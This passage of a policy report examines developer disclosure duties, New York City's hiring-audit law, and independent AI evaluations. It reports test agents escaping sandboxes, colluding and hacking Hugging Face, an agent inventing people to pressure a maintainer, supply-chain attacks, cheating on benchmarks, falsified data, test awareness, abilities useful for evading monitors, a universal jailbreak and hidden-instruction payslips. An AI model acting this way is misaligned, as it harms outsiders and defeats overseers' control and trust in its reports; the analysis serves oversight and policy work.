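After that, a hospital that wants the information will have to get it through its contract. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that vetting AI would now fall on them. A large hospital chain can probably insist on a description of the test data, but a rural hospital with one IT manager may not know to ask. The hospital is also unlikely to save money in exchange. Legal 500's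 *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC assumes developers will invest their savings in new technology instead of cutting prices. ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

### Why a warning to doctors is a weak precedent

Supporters of disclosure can point to the learned intermediary doctrine, which most US states follow. Under it, a drug maker generally meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctors who prescribe the drug. A doctor knows the patient's history and other medicines, and can judge whether the drug is worth the risk for that person. By analogy, the software company would warn the bank, and the bank would look after the loan applicant.

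But before a doctor reads the warning on a new drug, the maker must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually through controlled trials, that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. FDA staff examine the evidence and approve the wording of the label. The doctor has to decide whether the drug suits a particular patient, but can leave it to the FDA to judge whether the drug works at all. The doctrine determines who receives the warning and doesn't remove the earlier review.

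Hospitals bought Epic's first sepsis model based on an information sheet and had to find out for themselves whether it worked. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that the FDA does not review some health AI products, and asks what standards developers should use to validate them. Banks also do not need a US regulator's approval before using an AI loan agent.

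A bank also protects applicants less well than a doctor protects patients, because a doctor has a professional duty to act in the patient's interest, whereas a bank deals with applicants at arm's length and may gain from a decision that harms them. Courts have declined to apply the doctrine where no doctor makes an individual judgement. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a federal appeals court held that the maker of a polio vaccine had to ensure that warnings reached the people receiving it, because a mass vaccination clinic gave it to everyone who came. A loan officer who signs off hundreds of an agent's recommendations a day is more like that clinic than like a family doctor.

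### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires independent audits of automated hiring tools instead of relying on employers to check the tools themselves. Under Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, employers can't use a tool that hasn't had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

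The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law requires these ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity but not for age, so the audit wouldn't measure the kind of bias that Michelle Daily described to Colorado's senators. The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the law and its rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

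*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues of only nineteen employers that published an audit in the first six months of New York City's law. That is very few for a city of that size, but we can't infer from it how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. A job applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has concluded that its software falls outside the definition, or doesn't use such software.

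The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had much the same difficulty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that an audit published in December 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post their audits.

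According to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one. The 17 were not proven violations, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

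New York's experience is also a warning to supporters of independent review. The city required an outside check before use, but it relied on deployers to admit they needed one and let them choose the auditor. Developers of frontier models would find it harder to avoid a similar law, because it is widely known which laboratories release these models. A regulator would still need staff to check whether each review took place and what it covered.

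### What deployers can test better than anyone else

A deployer has its own cases, which no outside reviewer starts with. The 2026 test of Epic's second model shows how much this matters. At each health system, the researchers found the alert threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last two columns are rough calculations from the published rates, for patients the researchers could include.

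| Health system | AUC | Threshold for catching 60% of cases | Patients flagged per 1,000 | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | about 190 | about 25 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | about 150 | about 38 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | about 80 | about 21 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | about 50 | about 11 |

Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's nurses would have had more false alarms if they had used Michigan's threshold of 14. An outside laboratory could measure the model's accuracy perfectly at one hospital and still give another hospital the wrong threshold. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to validate the model locally. Epic also tunes the second version on each hospital's past patients, so no two hospitals use exactly the same model.

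The bank can test its loan agent in a similar way. It can take a few hundred old applications, including many from part-time and self-employed people, and have experienced staff work out each applicant's income from the original documents. It then runs the agent on the same documents, without letting the output affect any customer, and compares the two sets of figures for each group of applicants. It should repeat the test when the developer announces a material update.

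What the bank counts as a right answer matters as much here as it did for sepsis. If the bank only checks whether the agent agrees with past loan decisions, it may repeat Epic's mistake and reward the agent for copying its loan officers, including their prejudices. Verified income is a better standard for checking how the agent reads payslips. To judge the agent's recommendations, the bank would want to compare them with repayment records, but it has those only for people it lent to.

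The size of the test determines which faults it can find. If a fault affects a share *r* of applications, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* randomly chosen applications is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*r*. If the agent misreads 2% of part-time payslips, about 150 of them should be enough to reveal the problem, which is a few days' work for a small team. A fault that affects one application in 100,000 would take about 300,000 applications. The bank's old files probably contain no forged payslips with hidden instructions, so a test on those files would miss that attack however many the bank used.

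## Which harms can a warning to deployers not prevent?

A developer's warning can prevent harm only if a deployer is there to act on it, controls whatever causes the harm, and wants to prevent it. The developer must also know of the danger when it writes the warning. At least one of these conditions fails in four cases: harm during the developer's own training and testing, harm to outsiders, deliberate misuse by the recipient, and abilities discovered after the warning.

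### Harm before anyone deploys the model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to learn how capable the models were and what safeguards they would need after release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its products have.

Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but agents found ways to exchange messages through a shared internal service and to get online. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says that none of this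 affected its customers' data or its products.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left messages for each other during training, then reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May |
| 26 to 27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
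| 4 to 8 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 8 to 13 July | Got back in touch with each other and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know of the break-in |
| 13 to 19 July | Broke into OpenAI's research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 to 21 July | Gained administrator access to a research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to the attack, and it disclosed its role |

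Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The model had no deployers to receive instructions for use or write an impact assessment. SB 53's transparency report is due when a developer releases a model, so none would have been due for this one.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

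Many agents had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the required way. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to check their methods. The investigators believe the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer did not check methods, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

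In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. The investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that the model made mistakes and, since it had cooperated in the attack, may also have misled them.

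A warning could have helped only if it reached someone inside OpenAI who could stop the tests. The leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know what another team had seen in May.

### Harm to outsiders

Hugging Face was not deploying the research model that attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and went to the police without knowing who was responsible. It knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents also got into a system belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into a user's account on a service that OpenAI did not name.

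OpenAI could not have warned these victims individually, because the agents picked their targets as they went. General security advice might have helped a little, since the agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. But the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, which OpenAI could not have warned the company to fix.

Outsiders are better protected when a deployer stands between them and the agent. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some took greater risks as their reasoning effort increased. Knowing this, the software company in the loan example could design its agent to stop and report a missing document rather than look for a colleague's password.

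But the deployer pays for the precaution, while the outsider gets most of the benefit. Suppose monitoring the agent costs the bank $200,000 a year and prevents a 1% chance of a $50 million loss to another company. Monitoring costs less than the $500,000 expected loss it prevents, so under Learned Hand's formula the bank should do it. But if the bank expects to pay only a quarter of the loss, because the victim might fail to prove its case, its expected liability is $125,000. A fully informed bank considering only money would then skip the monitoring.

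### Misuse by the recipient

A warning helps careful people avoid harm. It won't deter someone who wants to break into a company's network, and a document describing the model's hacking ability may help that person choose a model. OpenAI expects that as models with abilities like those of its agents become more widely available, other people may use those abilities deliberately.

OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers when agents running on the model were tested. Ordinary customers get the model with its protections in place, so filters, account checks and monitoring are most of what keeps a criminal customer from using the same abilities. An outside tester can try to get past these safeguards before release. Honest deployers seldom have the skill or permission to try, and a dishonest deployer that got past them wouldn't report it.

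Disclosure is more useful when the deployer is honest and the attacker is someone else. If the software company tells the bank that forged payslips can carry hidden instructions, the bank can screen applicants' files. If the deployer is the attacker, the developer has to notice the misuse and cut off access itself.

### Abilities that appear after the warning

A developer bases its warning on the tests it has run. Someone may later discover an ability those tests missed, or add one by giving the model new tools, more time or other agents to work with.

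The attack on Hugging Face is an example of the last of these. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even over a long run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that others could learn from the results. If a developer tests agents one at a time, its system card will not show what hundreds can do together. OpenAI's later trials of Astra, which allowed up to 64 helper agents, came closer to measuring this.

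Behaviour also depends on the software around the model. After the incident, OpenAI measured how prone a model was to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. This tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. But the software company builds its loan agent with its own instructions and tools, so it can't assume that its agent will show the same drop.

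Training can change a model's behaviour too. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they had no legitimate reason to access, and some received rewards for results they got that way. A warning based on an early version could have understated the problem in a later one.

Developers can send updated warnings, and a bank that gets one promptly can restrict its agent or turn it off. Colorado's 2026 act requires developers to report material updates to their products, but a new discovery about an unchanged model may not count as a material update. Even a prompt notice comes too late for the people harmed in the incident that revealed the model's ability.

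### Was the attack foreseeable?

Colorado and the EU require developers to disclose, at most, the harms they know of or could reasonably foresee. If OpenAI could not have foreseen the attack, even a much broader duty to warn might not have covered it.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also argues that outsiders should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The unfair competition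 claim rests partly on OpenAI's public assurances about safety, which Bonta calls deceptive.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's fullest answer, from its spokesperson Drew Pusateri. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have indeed said that their models hacked real systems during testing, though they said so only after the Hugging Face attack. A danger that many companies share can still be one that each should have guarded against.

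No court has ruled on the allegations. The published accounts support some of them better than others:

| What California alleges | What the published accounts show |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have led to an earlier response |
| OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face | In its August account, OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July led it to the attack |
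| OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading | OpenAI accepts that some monitors did not run on these tests, but not that it misled anyone |
| OpenAI has lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The state attributes the figure to OpenAI, and these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks |
| OpenAI has obstructed the state's investigation | OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office |

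Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how it is described, as with the agent that borrows a password. One of the investigators, an expert on agent behaviour, published a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Her surprise suggests that "entirely foreseeable" may be too strong for an attack in which about 700 agents cooperated and used previously unknown flaws. But she presumably had not seen OpenAI's internal alerts before the attack, and negligence law does not generally require a defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events.

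On the broader description, California has the better argument. By late May at least one OpenAI team knew that an agent had reached the internet against the rules, and the company received further warnings in June and early July. OpenAI already ran monitors on the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, and extending them to these tests would probably have been a small burden compared with the harm that hundreds of hacking agents could do.

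Even if California proves its case, a warning to deployers would be no more useful against this kind of harm, because OpenAI could have foreseen the attack and still had no deployer to warn. The suit does show another use for disclosure, since a state can try to hold a company to its public assurances. The penalty may be modest. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which would come to $400,000 if a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants. A court could count them differently, though, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

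### The AI Kill Switch Act

Members of Congress have proposed an emergency power for incidents in which an AI system escapes control. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a company to restrict or shut down a system. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

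The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. A covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack grew out of a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out of that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer would have a good argument that the exclusion still applied.

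Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to another possible gap, since the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and OpenAI had not released the research model. This gap may be narrower than it looks, because OpenAI sells other models that probably meet the bill's thresholds for training cost and revenue.

According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the posted draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the sponsors could hardly have planned for this case. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July and cited the breach as an example of the risks it addresses. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the session.

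Some exclusion for testing is sensible, because developers routinely provoke bad behaviour in tests and reports of every instance would overwhelm the department. Congress could keep that benefit while limiting the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the developer's own systems.

### Would review before release have caught it?

The timing of the attack is also a problem for supporters of independent review, because review just before release is no better than disclosure at preventing this kind of harm. If outsiders examine only models that are about to launch, they would never have received the research model. A review of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release might have revealed something about how its agents behave, but it would not normally have covered the safety of OpenAI's test environment.

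The case supports an earlier review, before a developer runs its most capable models on hacking tasks with safeguards switched off. These tests are meant to show how dangerous the model is, and the reviewer won't have their results yet, so the review has to assume that the model may be better at escaping than any before it.

A reviewer might still have missed the flaws that the agents combined to get out. Nobody had known about them, even though OpenAI had tested the environment. But a reviewer could have asked simpler questions, such as whether monitors covered these tests and who had the authority to stop them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors with hindsight after the attack.

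An outside reviewer would probably have had the best chance to intervene between 5 and 8 July, after the security team had opened an incident and before testing resumed. OpenAI did not yet understand what the agents' message board and internet access meant. A reviewer who had seen the May observations and the June alert might have insisted on an explanation before the restart. But OpenAI's on-call staff saw the June alert and let the test continue, and an outsider might have made the same mistake. Even a reviewer who gave the right advice might not have prevented the restart without the power to delay it.

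Outsiders can't inspect every internal test this closely. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to analyse activity mostly from a single week. Having outsiders check a developer's controls before its riskiest tests, and again after a serious warning, would be more practical. METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

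OpenAI has since tightened its rules and now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A reviewer could trigger such an alert before the next round of hacking tests and check whether anyone stops the run.

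## What have independent evaluators found?

The value of an outside test depends partly on what the developer has already published. The test can produce a new finding, or it can correct or confirm the developer's estimate. Even confirmation is useful, because a bank or regulator may have had no other reason to believe the developer.

Many of the best-documented results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sometimes before release.

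### Attacks that nobody asked for

In July 2026 AISI set seven models a hacking exercise on two simulated company networks, with 122 runs across the models. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do without them.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and help write. The agent had invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

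AISI then reviewed the records of all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These percentages don't reliably predict how often either model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent. An agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

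AISI's own set-up contributed, because some of its prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI also had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, as OpenAI points out in its account of the incident. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the public already knew that agents could break into real companies during tests. The new finding was that an agent would try to deceive real people to achieve its goal, which AISI had never seen before.

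AISI later built a test based on incidents of this kind. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), it placed OpenAI's models in simulations of difficult hacking exercises. In the simulations, earlier attempts at the exercise had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated everything the tested model saw, so it could not reach any real system.

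A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one against an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

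OpenAI had given a different impression when it released Astra on 3 September, describing it in the system card as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra also rarely attacked a decoy server that OpenAI had placed within reach during hacking tasks.

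OpenAI and AISI may both be right about the situations they tested. Most coding tasks give an agent little reason to break the rules, whereas AISI chose conditions in which the agent seemed to have no permitted way left to finish the task. AISI's result therefore corrects OpenAI's general claim but does not show that OpenAI's figures were wrong.

OpenAI included AISI's early results in the card, which gave careful readers some warning. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. But the card omitted AISI's figures for Sol, Astra's predecessor, so readers couldn't tell that Astra did worse on this test. AISI published the comparison on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

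AISI's main reservation is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. An agent that attacks only fake targets is less worrying than one that attacks real ones, but in earlier real incidents, models from other developers went out of bounds after wrongly concluding that parts of their surroundings were simulated. An agent's belief that its surroundings are simulated is therefore weak protection for outsiders.

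### One model, three measurements

METR estimates how long a task an AI model can handle by giving it more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

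| How METR treated a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given, as the estimate is beyond what the tasks can measure |

A made-up example shows why the choice of how to count cheating matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 10, and its time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If the evaluator leaves out the four cheating attempts, the rate is 3 out of 6, and the horizon is about 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 out of 10, and the horizon is longer than 16 hours.

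None of these methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR still reached a judgement. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This agreed with OpenAI's position, but METR relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it, so its judgement was not fully independent of OpenAI.

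According to R&D World, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledged instances of cheating and of fabricated research results. METR went further by showing how common the cheating was, and that it made a widely quoted measure of AI progress unreliable for this model.

METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it. A later model that misbehaved much less could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators can't tell whether it has through ordinary pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

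### Where outsiders agreed with developers

OpenAI reported in the Astra card that the model's written reasoning had become less useful for catching misbehaviour. AISI tested two abilities that could help a model avoid a monitor. The first was solving competition maths problems without writing out reasoning. Astra's 50% time horizon, meaning how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol.

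The second was following instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Astra complied in 93% of AISI's samples and Sol in 48%. In OpenAI's own version of this test, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length samples and Sol in 16.1%. The two organisations used different tests, so their percentages differ, but both found a large increase. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it warned that Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training.

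METR has also checked a developer's reasoning instead of testing the model itself. In October 2025, it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument.

The most striking agreement is about Astra's hacking ability, which OpenAI had rated Critical before the release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had left some doubt about that rating because the model solved none of the hardest challenges.

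On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The AI agent started without login credentials and had to gain administrator control of the network's research section. AISI gave it this goal and nothing else, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished. An unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth run short. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs probably has a true success rate above 78% under the same conditions, because a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the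 time.

Independent evaluators, like developers, can underestimate a model. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did. That spring, GPT-5.5 had completed an easier AISI network in only 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

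Zero Energy supports OpenAI's rating. It is closer than most of Irregular's tests to the attack on a hardened target in OpenAI's definition, and AISI observed the models devising new techniques. But the task was easier than a real attack because no human defenders watched the network, some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended.

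The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

### Getting past the safeguards

A dangerous ability matters less if the public can't use it, so evaluators also try to defeat the safeguards. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI describes this finding in its guidance for evaluators, which suggests it took the result seriously.

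The problem extends beyond OpenAI. By December 2025 AISI had found some way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT). But the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. The department presents this as good news, and it is, although several hours of expert work is not much for a determined attacker.

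### A trial that pointed the other way

Outside evidence can also make a risk look smaller. Developers mostly rely on written questions about laboratory work, but Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without help from AI models. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

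With two groups of about equal size, that is roughly four people against five. The models had no measurable benefit on this outcome, although they can outscore experts on written tests. AISI had been more worried. The December 2025 press release says AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach.

The trial is too small to rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from nine percentage points lower with AI help to six points higher. At the top of that range, the models would have nearly doubled the novices' chances. The trial also used models from mid-2025, more than a year older than Astra, and was not a review of a model for release.

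Even so, this kind of evidence could change a developer's decision. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" risk in biology as a precaution, and says in the system card that further laboratory studies may change this conclusion. If a larger trial with current models also found little benefit, OpenAI might be able to relax some safeguards that frustrate legitimate researchers. A large benefit would suggest that the written tests are a better warning than they now appear to be.

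### How far to trust the results

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI advises outside evaluators to state exactly what claim they are testing, because a valid test design depends on the claim. To find out the most a model can do, they should give it the best tools and a generous budget. To compare two models, they should keep the conditions the same. To test safeguards, they should attack them as hard as a realistic opponent would.

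OpenAI has a stake in how others test its models, but much of its advice to evaluators would make those models look more dangerous. For example, it warns that a test with too small a computing budget can miss an ability. When AISI raised the computing budget for one of its hacking tests tenfold, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget tested. When performance is still rising like this, OpenAI wants evaluators to describe their score as a lower bound.

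Cheating can instead inflate a score. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the model's work and removed the successes that came from cheating. Asking the model about its behaviour is not a reliable substitute for this review. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and The Decoder writes that the models described their own behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases. AISI found that even when a model admitted an action that counted as cheating, it often described the action as allowed.

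A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where a high score might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a version without this threat. It may have answered correctly because it thought it was being tested.

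Apollo had the same difficulty with Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because it had only three days for the work. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in about half of Apollo's samples. OpenAI could have presented the lower rate as a huge improvement.

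Three days is short for an evaluation, but not unusual. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days with Astra but received four, so it cut back its plans. A voluntary standard among evaluators suggests that an independent assessment often needs at least 20 business days. AISI also had limited time to test how well Astra can be monitored, and could not finish the tests in which the model acts as an agent, where evading a monitor would matter most.

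More time would not solve every problem with evaluations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings tested. OpenAI's advice does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, which is part of this problem. AISI built its supply-chain test, which looks for such behaviour, from past incidents, and it acknowledges that nobody yet has a good method for spotting kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

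Mallen did not conclude that the tests are useless. He thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat, they don't do it to pursue some long-term goal.

### When the test itself does harm

Outside tests other than AISI's in July have also affected real systems. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during the contractor's tests, which dated back to April, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google have also disclosed misconfigured evaluations.

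These incidents weaken the case for outside testing in one respect, because each additional organisation that runs a powerful model with its safeguards off is another place where someone can make a mistake. A law meant to reduce risk could increase it by requiring more tests without setting rules for containing them.

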